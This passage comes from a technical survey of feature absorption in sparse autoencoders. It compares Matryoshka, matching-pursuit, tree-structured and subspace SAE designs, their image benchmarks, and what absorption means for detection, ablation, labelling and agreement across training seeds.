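In the two-concept model, sparsity pressure favors an SAE whose "dog" latent is inactive on beagles. Tying the encoder and decoder weights doesn't always prevent this, so researchers have tried bigger changes to the loss and the encoder.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several SAEs of increasing size, and each must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and choose sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

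$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "beagle" latent. If the "dog" latent skips beagles, the smallest dictionary has nothing to write on a beagle photograph, and its error rises. In their toy model, Bussmann and colleagues also count the L1 penalty at every size. With the orthogonal unit vectors $g$ ("dog") and $s$ ("beagle") from the two-concept model, a beagle photograph then costs:

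| Code | Error with the "dog" latent alone | Error with both latents | L1 penalty over both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 |

The faithful code has the lower loss as long as the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is below about 0.63. Above that, absorption still pays.

A BatchTopK version has no L1 penalty, so the faithful code has the lower loss whenever both latents can fire. If only one can fire, the faithful code has an error of 1 at each size and the absorbed code has an error of 2 at the small size, so their total errors are equal. The nested loss therefore weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it.

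Bussmann and colleagues first tried the Matryoshka SAE on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a tree. When a child concept's latent fired, the parent's latent stopped firing in a standard SAE but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE.

They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

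This is a large improvement, but first letters are an easy case for the design. "Starts with S" is common enough to appear in the smallest dictionary, well before the latent for "short". A rarer parent such as "hound" might enter at the same size as "beagle". Every nested dictionary would then contain both latents or neither, so the loss would not protect the "hound" latent from absorption. In the Gemma SAE, more than half of the latents enter at the last size. Drawing the sizes at random for each batch would sometimes separate such pairs, but when Bussmann and colleagues tried this, fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma.

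*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* likewise describes Matryoshka SAEs as strong candidates for large dictionaries but not a full cure.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) criticises TopK SAEs for their rigid limit on active latents. Its Matryoshka SAE nests the sparsity levels instead of the dictionaries. It makes several reconstructions of each input, all with latents chosen from the whole dictionary. One uses only the few strongest latents, and the others use progressively more.

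The theoretical case for this version is weaker. An absorbed code reconstructs a beagle exactly at every sparsity level, so no term in the loss penalises it. The design only reduces the reward for saving a slot, because the sparsest reconstruction is just one part of the loss. Grandien and colleagues tested a version with eight levels, in which the sparsest has 22% of the total weight.

### Matching-pursuit SAEs

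*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder scores all the latents at once. A matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, picks one latent at a time and subtracts what that latent writes before picking the next. It starts with the residual $r_0 = x - b_{\text{dec}}$ and repeats two steps:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j \; d_j \cdot r_{t-1} \qquad\qquad r_t = r_{t-1} - (d_{j_t} \cdot r_{t-1})\, d_{j_t}$$

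After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just used. On a beagle photograph, the "dog" latent would ideally fire first and remove $g$, leaving $s$ for the "beagle" latent. Costa and colleagues designed the method for hierarchies in which parent features are orthogonal to their children but sibling features, such as "beagle" and "pug", can overlap.

The MP-SAE was tested on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. In ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, the children's latents absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. The MP-SAE recovered the relations between parents and children and among siblings, except when the siblings overlapped too strongly.

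Hedging would explain the Matryoshka SAE's fault, because its smallest dictionary is a narrow SAE. Suppose a parent always appears with one of three equally common children. The best single direction for the smallest dictionary is then the parent plus the average child. Each child's latent has to correct for that average, and each pair of corrections has a cosine similarity of −0.5.

The matching-pursuit rule keeps the "dog" latent active only if the SAE hasn't already learned an absorbing direction. If its latents are $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$, as in the earlier counterexample with tied weights, the "beagle" latent fires first on a beagle and leaves nothing for the "dog" latent to reconstruct. If the dog component has strength $a$ and the breed component has strength $b$, the "dog" latent fires first only when $a$ is more than about 2.4 times $b$.

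That absorbing direction saves a step, so training may favor it. Results from a real language model fit this. *Tree SAE* compares several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents each. In the first-letter test, MP-SAEs had clearly more absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs, and more splitting.

Costa and colleagues' own measurements also suggest this. In an MP-SAE, the decoder directions overlap more than in other SAEs, but those of latents that fire together overlap less. A "beagle" latent that writes part of $g$ overlaps with the "dog" latent, so the two would seldom fire together.

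*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that MP-SAEs learn hierarchical features, based on small experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The ten digit labels have no parent categories, so the dataset can't show whether a general latent fails to activate on a specific case.

### Tree-structured SAEs

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the encoder. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A latent $i$ with parent $p$ can fire only when its parent does:

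$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the "beagle" latent's parent is the "dog" latent, turning off the "dog" latent turns off the "beagle" latent too, so turning off the parent gives the SAE no advantage. The loss also resembles the Matryoshka loss, in that the first layer has to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two layers have to reconstruct it together, and so on.

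The rule protects only the parents that the SAE has assigned. A "beagle" latent with no parent, or with "brown" as its parent, can still absorb "dog". The gate opens at any positive activation, so a "dog" latent that fires at 0.01 is enough to open it. The design relies on the layered loss to prevent that kind of weakening.

A parent and child that fire together may not have related meanings either. One tree SAE had a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly on political words. By the firing rule alone, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. It trains a probe for the child's concept, calls the probe's direction $d_c^*$, and scores the pair as

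$$S = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child's and parent's latents. The score catches unrelated pairs but not absorption. If $d_c^*$ points along $g + s$, the faithful pair and the absorbed pair both score 0.71, because in both cases the parent's latent writes $g$. Only their firing patterns tell them apart.

In the GPT-2 tests, tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had much less than TopK SAEs across L0 values from 32 to 80. At a smaller size of 6,144 latents, tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs.

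### Subspace SAEs

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* questions the assumption that each concept is a single direction. For example, language models seem to arrange the months in a ring, which takes at least two dimensions. An ordinary SAE has to use a separate latent for each small part of the ring.

The paper proves a lower bound on how many. Suppose a concept fills $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and an SAE may use only $k < d$ latents for it at a time. Keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ then takes at least

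$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a two-dimensional concept with one active latent, halving the allowed error doubles the bound.

A second proof shows that, with an L1 penalty, adding another direction can lower the loss even when an SAE already has a full set of orthogonal directions for a concept. For example, if the existing directions are $g$ and $s$, adding the diagonal $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ can lower the loss. The "beagle" latent writes this diagonal when it absorbs "dog".

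The proposed SAE gives each latent group $i$ a matrix $D_i$ of several directions instead of one. For each input it keeps only the $s$ strongest groups (this $s$ is a number, not the beagle direction):

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in \text{top } s} D_i\, z_i(x)$$

The vector $z_i$ describes where the input lies within the group. A further penalty, on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), lets a group use fewer dimensions when it doesn't need them all.

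A single "dog" group could fire on every dog and record the breed in $z_i$. Sparsity is measured by the number of active groups, so recording the breed wouldn't make the representation less sparse. The incentive for absorption returns if beagles get their own group, because a "beagle" group that includes $g$ would let the SAE leave the "dog" group inactive. Breeds may also suit the method less well than months, since 118 breeds could need dozens of dimensions.

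In experiments on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, subspace SAEs had less absorption than ordinary SAEs. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, they also had less absorption for families of concepts, but their reconstruction was worse. Subspace SAEs also reduced splitting. In Mistral-7B, 12 latents dominated the representation of the months in an ordinary SAE, compared with two groups in a subspace SAE.

### Comparing the designs on images

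The absorption results so far come from language models or artificial data. Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE on images:

- a standard TopK SAE
- a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries
- a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels
- an MP-SAE
- H-SAE, which has 361 general latents, each with 16 specific latents that can fire only when it does
- EWG-SAE, which divides the latents into separate groups and penalises activity less in the smaller groups

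They didn't include *Tree SAE*'s design or a subspace SAE, though H-SAE uses a similar gate to a tree SAE.

The main backbones were CLIP ViT-L/14 and the base-sized DINOv2. The researchers took one vector per image from each, so they didn't have to decide what a single patch shows. The images came from CC3M, a collection of web pictures with captions. They used 500,000 images to find parents and children, another 500,000 to measure them, and the rest for training. Nearly every SAE had 6,144 latents, with 64 active per image, and the researchers trained each type from three random seeds. They repeated the comparison on patch tokens from Gemma-4 E2B.

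CC3M has no tree of categories, so they had to find the parents and children in the latents' behaviour. They used a method from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which trains its own Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's patch features. For latents $i$ and $j$ with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, it computes

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{x:\; a_i > 0,\; a_j > 0} a_j(x)}{\sum_{x:\; a_j > 0} a_j(x)}$$

This is the share of $j$'s total activation that falls on images where $i$ also fires. Grandien and colleagues made $i$ a parent of $j$ when this share was at least 0.9. They then removed small isolated families, latents with hundreds of children, and links that skipped a generation.

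The threshold keeps the worst cases of absorption out of the graph. If the "dog" latent is inactive on every beagle, $C$ is 0, and the method doesn't link the two latents. H-SAE is the exception, because its graph comes from its design.

### Three ways to measure a parent and its child

Grandien and colleagues define several scores for the resulting graph, three of which relate most directly to absorption. Let $a_p$ be the activation of the parent's latent and $a_c$ the activation of the child's.

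- **Activation implication** is the share of images with an active child on which the parent is active too: $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$.
- **Activation dominance** is the share of images on which the parent is at least as strong as the child, counting only images where both fire: $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\, a_c > 0)$.
- **Conditional correlation** is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, over images where at least one child fires.

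In the invented example below, "beagle" is the only child latent. The three "dog" columns are for three different SAEs given the same four photographs.

| Photograph | "beagle" | "dog", faithful | "dog", soft absorption | "dog", hard absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Implication** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
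| **Dominance** | | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| **Correlation** | | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.74 |

In the soft case, the "beagle" latent adds 0.75 units of the dog direction for every unit of its activation, and the "dog" latent adds only the remainder. On the fourth photograph, the remainder is $1.6 - 0.75 \times 1.6 = 0.4$. Implication does not detect this at all, because the "dog" latent never reaches zero.

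Dominance misses the hard case because it leaves out the photographs on which the "dog" latent does not activate. On the other two, the latent appears to work normally. The scores therefore have to be read together.

### Hard and soft absorption in the results

The TopK SAE's latents already formed sensible families. On CLIP, about a third of them were in the graph, and children were usually more specific than their parents. But dominance and correlation were low, and a general latent often fired without any of its children. The table shows the results on CLIP, with graph sizes averaged over three seeds.

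| SAE | Latents in the graph | Latents at level 3 or deeper | How parents and children fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Low dominance and correlation |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | No real improvement on TopK, often slightly worse |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | Better than TopK overall |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | Generally the better of the two Matryoshka designs |
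| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | Fired together by design, but with poorly correlated strengths |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | No pair passed the threshold and pruning |

The average correlation was above zero for every SAE with a graph, but each also had a substantial number of families with a negative correlation, meaning the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. This is the main evidence for soft absorption, and none of the designs eliminated it. In H-SAE, a gate required each general latent to be active whenever its specific latents were, but this wasn't enough to make the general latent's strength consistent.

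The evidence for hard absorption is less direct because the threshold removes most of it. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked latents by the similarity of their activations, implication fell substantially. For the MP-SAE it was only 0.122, so the parent was inactive on 88% of the images where the child was active. Dominance was 0.942, which gives the same misleading combination of low implication and high dominance as in the hard column above.

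But only 3% of the MP-SAE's pairs had a supposed child that was more specific than its parent, as "beagle" is more specific than "dog", so the 88% isn't an absorption rate.

The specificity test seems sound. It compares how similar the images that activate each latent are to one another, since a more specific latent should have more similar images. On ImageNet's own category tree, the test identified the child category as more specific than its parent 94% of the time.

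The nested-dictionary SAE did poorly on the same test. Most of its latents in the graph were abstract, and its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. Part of its improvement may therefore come from having fewer specific latents that could absorb general ones. In the original SAEBench results, dead latents similarly made ReLU SAEs look better than they were.

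The nested-sparsity SAE had a different weakness, which was that about 1,700 of its latents on CLIP overlapped heavily with a sibling, firing together on more than half of the images on which either fired. Near-duplicates tend to fire together, so some of its good scores may reflect redundancy rather than general latents that stay active. Many of its families did make sense. One bird latent had a chicken latent below it, which had latents for hens, roosters and eggs. Another family grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use "pool" for both.

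Low dominance can also occur without absorption. If a backbone represents "dog" with strength 0.2 and "beagle" with strength 1, a faithful SAE has a dominance of 0. A negative correlation is better evidence, but it could also come from the backbone, for instance if CLIP represents "dog" less strongly in images of the most typical beagles. Distinguishing absorption from these cases requires checking whether the child's latent adds the parent's direction to the reconstruction, which none of these scores does.

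The evaluation also kept only the 64 strongest latents on each image, so a "dog" latent that ranked 65th counted as inactive even if no "beagle" latent had absorbed its direction. This matters most for the nested-sparsity SAE, which was also trained with larger limits.

### What the designs cost

All six SAEs used 64 active latents in the reconstruction tests, so any loss in quality has to appear as higher reconstruction error. The table gives this error as the percentage of variance missing from the reconstruction.

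| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 30.4% | 18.5% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 26.5% | 21.7% |
| MP-SAE | 6.1% | 14.2% | 14.5% |

The Matryoshka designs barely reduced explained variance on CLIP and reduced it by two or three percentage points on DINOv2. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar reduction on Gemma-2-2B, where their Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and a BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. Training with five nested sizes also took about 50% longer.

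The MP-SAE had by far the lowest error but was the worst at keeping general latents active. We would expect this from the two-concept model, since absorption is an efficient way to reconstruct an activation. Its encoder also runs 64 steps in sequence, while the others need one pass. In the GPT-2 tests, its latents were harder to interpret than those of the other designs.

Tree SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than both TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Their main drawback is dead latents, because a latent can't learn while its parent is inactive. *Tree SAE* reduces the problem by periodically moving dead latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors. In one four-layer SAE, 8% of the latents in one layer were dead without these moves, and almost none were dead with them. The paper still lists a high number of dead latents among the design's limitations.

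Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing the sparsity limit itself. A faithful description of a beagle might need latents for "dog", "hunting dog", "hound" and "beagle", whereas with absorption "beagle" alone is enough. An SAE with a higher L0 could activate all four, but a longer list of active latents is harder to read.

### Prospects for DeiT

Nobody appears to have tried any of these designs on DeiT. Ro and colleagues trained ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on DeiT III. Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAEs on a ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP (an image-and-text model similar to CLIP), but their comparison across these four backbones concerns reconstruction.

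Grandien and colleagues found the same trends on every backbone they tested and concluded that how an SAE is trained matters more than the backbone. This gives some reason to expect a similar ranking on DeiT. But none of their backbones was a classifier trained only on specific labels, and the TopK SAE's graph was less than half as large on DINOv2 as on CLIP.

Nested dictionaries look like the most promising design for DeiT's "dog" latent. ImageNet has so many dog classes that a general "dog" latent would be useful in a small dictionary. In Grandien and colleagues' version, the smallest dictionary has 96 latents, too few for each of the 118 breeds to have its own. Hedging should do little damage here. If the breeds are equally common and their directions are orthogonal and as strong as the dog direction, the best "dog" latent is about 5 degrees from the dog direction, compared with 13 degrees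 in the earlier hedging example, which had only one breed direction.

MP-SAEs look less suitable. DeiT's breed components are probably strong, so an absorbing "beagle" latent would usually fire before the "dog" latent.

To compare a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE fairly, researchers would train both on the same DeiT layer, with the same width and L0, and count the breeds for which each SAE's "dog" latent does not activate. They would also have to count the breed latents in each SAE, because an SAE without a "beagle" latent has no latent for beagles that could absorb the "dog" feature.

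## What absorption does to the claim of an interpretable basis

Researchers who call an SAE's latents an interpretable basis usually mean that the latents match the units the network uses, that each latent has one meaning, and that another training run would find the same latents. ("Basis" is used loosely, since an SAE usually has far more latents than the activation has dimensions.) *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a strict version of this claim, in which the units are canonical, meaning unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

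Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe some researchers' hope of listing every feature in a model and then checking safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. Such a check assumes that if the relevant latent never fires, the behavior never occurs. Absorption undermines this assumption because a latent can fail to fire even when its feature is present.

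### Detection, ablation and labels

In the two-concept model, the absorbed "dog" latent has a recall of 80%, but its misses aren't random. It misses every photograph of a beagle, so more photographs of the same beagle don't help. If a detector instead missed a random fifth of dog photographs, it would miss all three photographs of the same dog less than 1% of the time. Using the absorbed latent to estimate the share of pictures that show dogs also gives 8% instead of 10%, however large the sample.

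Ablation can mislead in two opposite ways. Let $t$ be the vector the backbone adds for a terrier, orthogonal to the dog direction $g$ and the beagle direction $s$. Suppose the SAE has absorbed "dog" into the "beagle" latent but not into the "terrier" latent.

| Photograph | Original activation | After ablating the "dog" latent | After ablating the "beagle" latent | After removing everything along $g$ |
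|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | $g + s$ | $g + s$ | 0 | $s$ |
| Terrier | $g + t$ | $t$ | $g + t$ | $t$ |

Ablating the "dog" latent doesn't change the classifier's output on the beagle, so a researcher would conclude that the classifier recognises beagles without any general dog information. Ablating the "beagle" latent removes the dog component along with the breed, so it exaggerates how much the output depends on the breed. Chanin and colleagues found something similar in language models, where editing a letter's latent changed the answer on some tokens but not on others.

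The last column shows the result of subtracting $(x \cdot g)\,g$ from the activation, where $g$ is the "dog" latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent fires. This works on both photographs because the decoder direction is still correct.

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, which is unlikely to reveal absorption. Suppose the top 16 images for a "dog" latent are a random draw from 118 equally common breeds. Even if the latent worked perfectly, there would be no beagle among them 87% of the time, so the absence of beagles is little evidence of a problem. A researcher would need to look at about 350 images for a 95% chance of seeing one.

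Automated labelling has the same weakness. Paulo and Belrose scored written explanations of latents on 100 inputs that activate the latent and 100 that don't. If someone did this on ImageNet for a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on beagles, the 100 non-activating images would include a beagle only about 11% of the time. Even then, it would count as one mistake in 200, so the label "dog" would still score almost perfectly.

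Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for auditing such labels in language models. They also observe that latents with arbitrary exceptions look fine in isolation, so their tool starts by having people compare pairs of similar latents. This should catch two latents that split mathematical terms arbitrarily, but it may not catch "dog" and "beagle", because the boundary looks sensible. To find the gap, someone has to collect beagle photographs and check whether the "dog" latent fires on them.

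### Merged concepts as the cheapest code

The sparsity objective itself may cause absorption. As in the two-concept model, the shortest accurate description of an activation need not list the parts the network uses.

Leask and colleagues show that the problem can arise without a parent and child feature. If a network represents three colors and three shapes independently, an SAE with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it can describe the blue square with a single active latent. The wider SAE gives the sparser code, but it has no latent for "blue".

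To see whether real SAEs do this, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. The SAEs came from one layer of GPT-2 small and had between 768 and 98,304 latents. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were new in this sense, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, and some of these resembled several of its latents, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

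They also trained a meta-SAE, like the one that split the "Einstein" latent, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each latent using about four parts from a set of 2,304. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of small SAEs.

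This is good evidence that large SAEs merge concepts, but weaker evidence about absorption in particular, because a meta-SAE decomposes only the latents' decoder directions. The parts it finds aren't clearly indivisible either, since they explain only 55% of the variance in those directions and the meta-SAE is itself trained under sparsity pressure. Leask and colleagues say that their methods don't identify canonical units.

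Still, the two experiments together make a canonical SAE unlikely. Small SAEs miss concepts, large ones merge them, and no width in between is known to avoid both problems. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Repairs, and stability across training runs

The more hopeful view is that these are faults of current SAEs that researchers can fix. The best evidence for it is that absorption depends strongly on SAE design. Nested dictionaries cut the first-letter absorption rate in Gemma-2-2B by about 90%, and raising L0 also lowers it.

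Zhang and colleagues measured the drawbacks of raising L0 in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. They checked how often a letter's main latents fire when a more specific latent for that letter fires.

| L0 | Main latents fire when the specific latent does | Letters on which one main latent fires for at least half the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 8.9 |

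Going from 40 to 160 removes most of the absorption, but at 160 the best latent for a letter still has a precision of only 42%. By 640, a typical "S" latent also fires on most tokens for about eight other letters, so it no longer identifies "S". A repair that keeps the general latent active can therefore make it less specific.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random seed, which is a separate problem from absorption. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder direction. Only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and only 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared latents had clear explanations, so a single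 run misses concepts that another run would have found.

Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. Lowering L0 increases absorption, and longer training tends to, yet both made their seeds agree more. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, which they trained on MLP outputs, but they warn that the existing test may not suit such SAEs. ReLU SAEs agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did.

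Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

Removing the latents that rarely recurred across runs barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their firing less often. These latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, though, their decoder directions filled a similar, relatively low-dimensional part of the activation space in every run, which each SAE seems to divide differently.

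Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled latents from several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and was competitive on SAEBench. This supports the view that better training can fix much of the instability.

The stable latents may still show absorption. If training loss is lowest when the "dog" latent doesn't fire on beagles, the SAE may learn that faulty latent from every seed. The latent would then be perfectly stable, and a pool chosen for stability would keep it.

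### When two latents count as the same

Studies of stability need a rule for deciding whether latents from two SAEs are the same, and the common rules can overlook absorption. The table shows how this happens in the dog example by comparing latents from different SAEs, assuming $g$ and the breed directions are at right angles.

| Latents compared | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" that fires on all dogs, and "dog" that skips beagles | 1 | 0.71 |
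| "dog" that skips beagles, and "dog" that skips pugs | 1 | 0.50 |
| "beagle" that writes only $s$, and "beagle" that has absorbed "dog" | 0.71 | 1 |

Gerasimov and colleagues' rule requires only a decoder cosine of 0.7, so it accepts all three pairs. Paulo and Belrose's rule rejects only the pair in which each "dog" latent misses a different breed. Two SAEs can therefore have a high rate of agreement even when one's "dog" latent fires on beagles and the other's does not.

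*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* instead compares latents by their effects on a vision model's output. It ablates a latent and, separately, its match from another seed. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two resulting changes in output is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with SAEs half as wide. No pair passed when the study shuffled the matches.

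At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs of latents had both cosines above 0.7, but 208 of them still failed. This is direct evidence from vision models that latents with similar directions can act differently. Absorption is unlikely to be the main reason, because the SAEs had between 76 and 552 latents active per token, and such dense codes reduce the incentive for absorption.

The test also tolerates some absorption. Suppose a "dog" latent fires equally on all dogs and its match doesn't fire on a share $q$ of them. At the layer of the ablation, the error is exactly $q$. If beagles are a fifth of the dogs, a match that misses all of them has an error of 0.2 and would pass at that layer. If one latent misses beagles and the other misses an equally common breed, the error is 0.5 and the pair fails.

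Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire on the same input, or always fire together but have orthogonal decoder directions. They therefore let a latent correspond partly to several others. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, or energy, and move all the energy of one SAE onto the latents of another, minimizing the total penalty. The penalty is small for moving energy between latents that often fire together.

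With this method, absorption appears as a transfer. If the first SAE is faithful and the second has absorbed beagles, the energy moves like this:

| From the faithful SAE | To "dog" in the absorbing SAE | To "beagle" in the absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 80% | 20% |
| "beagle" | 0% | 100% |

The 20% is the share of dogs that are beagles. Half of the energy reaching the absorbing "beagle" latent comes from "dog", which is a fair description of what the latent does. A one-to-one match would show only that each latent has a counterpart.

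The proof covers only these four latents. In a full SAE, thousands of other latents compete for the same energy, so a transfer of 20% could have other causes. Suvorikova and colleagues studied small language models and didn't test absorption, but they found that a comparison between SAEs depends on the inputs. Agreement between the same SAEs was slightly higher on stories about animals than on stories about families. Similarly, an absorbing SAE and a faithful one would look identical on photographs without beagles.

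### Concepts as sets of inputs

Some of the problem may lie with the labels. A person chose the label "dog" for a latent that fires on most dogs but not on beagles, and that latent might be a good detector for something else.

Zhang and colleagues treat human concepts, like latents, as sets of inputs. A person's concept is the set of inputs to which the word for it applies, and interpreting a latent means finding a human concept whose set matches the inputs on which the latent fires.

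The test covered 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and used about 169,000 tokens labelled by first letter. A single latent closely matched its letter in only 5% of cases. More often, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens and on many others. For example, the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The best short description of such latents was roughly "this letter near the start", though even that was far from exact.

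Of 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs, none lay inside its parent latent's set, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the relevant letter. This was also surprising, because absorption is usually described as a narrow concept taking cases from the broad concept that contains it.

In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That second latent fires on tokens containing "st". Only 56% of those tokens start with S, and the rest have "st" somewhere else, as in "estanding" and "RestController". The categories "S near the start" and "st anywhere" overlap, though neither contains the other, and the SAE uses the narrower one where they overlap.

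Absorption partly guarantees the result of zero out of 7,067. A "beagle" latent that has fully absorbed "dog" never fires together with the "dog" latent, so the set of inputs that activate it can't lie inside the "dog" latent's set, even though every beagle is a dog. The guarantee is only partial because a latent counted as absorbing if it stood in for the parent on as few as three test tokens. The finding that half of the tokens fall outside the letter category is more informative, because it compares the latent with the human concept rather than with the faulty parent latent.

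Similarly, an SAE on DeiT might have a latent for long drooping ears that fires on beagles, basset hounds and some rabbits. If its decoder vector included part of the dog direction, the "dog" latent could fail to fire on beagles. Someone searching only for a "beagle" latent would miss the ear latent.

The mismatch extends beyond spelling. Zhang and colleagues also tested word lists that belong to broader groups, such as the days of the week within time words. In 60% of cases, the latent that best covered the list lay outside the one for the group, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same size. The SAEs did have their own hierarchies. When a latent's set fell mostly inside that of another fairly narrow latent, the first latent's concept was usually a kind of the second's, as with latents for Reuters and CNN inside one for news media.

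All of this comes from one language model given isolated tokens, with thresholds the researchers set by hand. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on image embeddings, but the ten ImageNet classes they used have no useful parent-child pairs, so they couldn't measure absorption there.

Sparsity pressure is the best explanation of why absorption happens. Labels can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs also absorb in toy models, where the researchers choose the concepts and the labels are correct by construction. Chanin and colleagues' ablations also showed that the model was using "starts with S" on the token "short", regardless of which tokens the S latent fired on. Labels do affect how much absorption a researcher counts.

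Zhang and colleagues also show that only 19% of the tokens that a letter's best latent missed were absorbed. Many of the others were words such as Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the model itself encodes weakly, so an SAE with no absorption would still miss them.

### Regions instead of directions

Everything so far assumes that the backbone represents each concept as a direction. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that a vision transformer's token is a sum of a few mixtures, each a weighted average of reference points called archetypes. For example, the token for a patch might combine "rabbit" from a mixture of animals, "brown" from a mixture of colors and "fluffy" from a mixture of textures. Under this proposal, a concept is a bounded region around its archetypes, and a token belongs to the concept if it lies inside that region.

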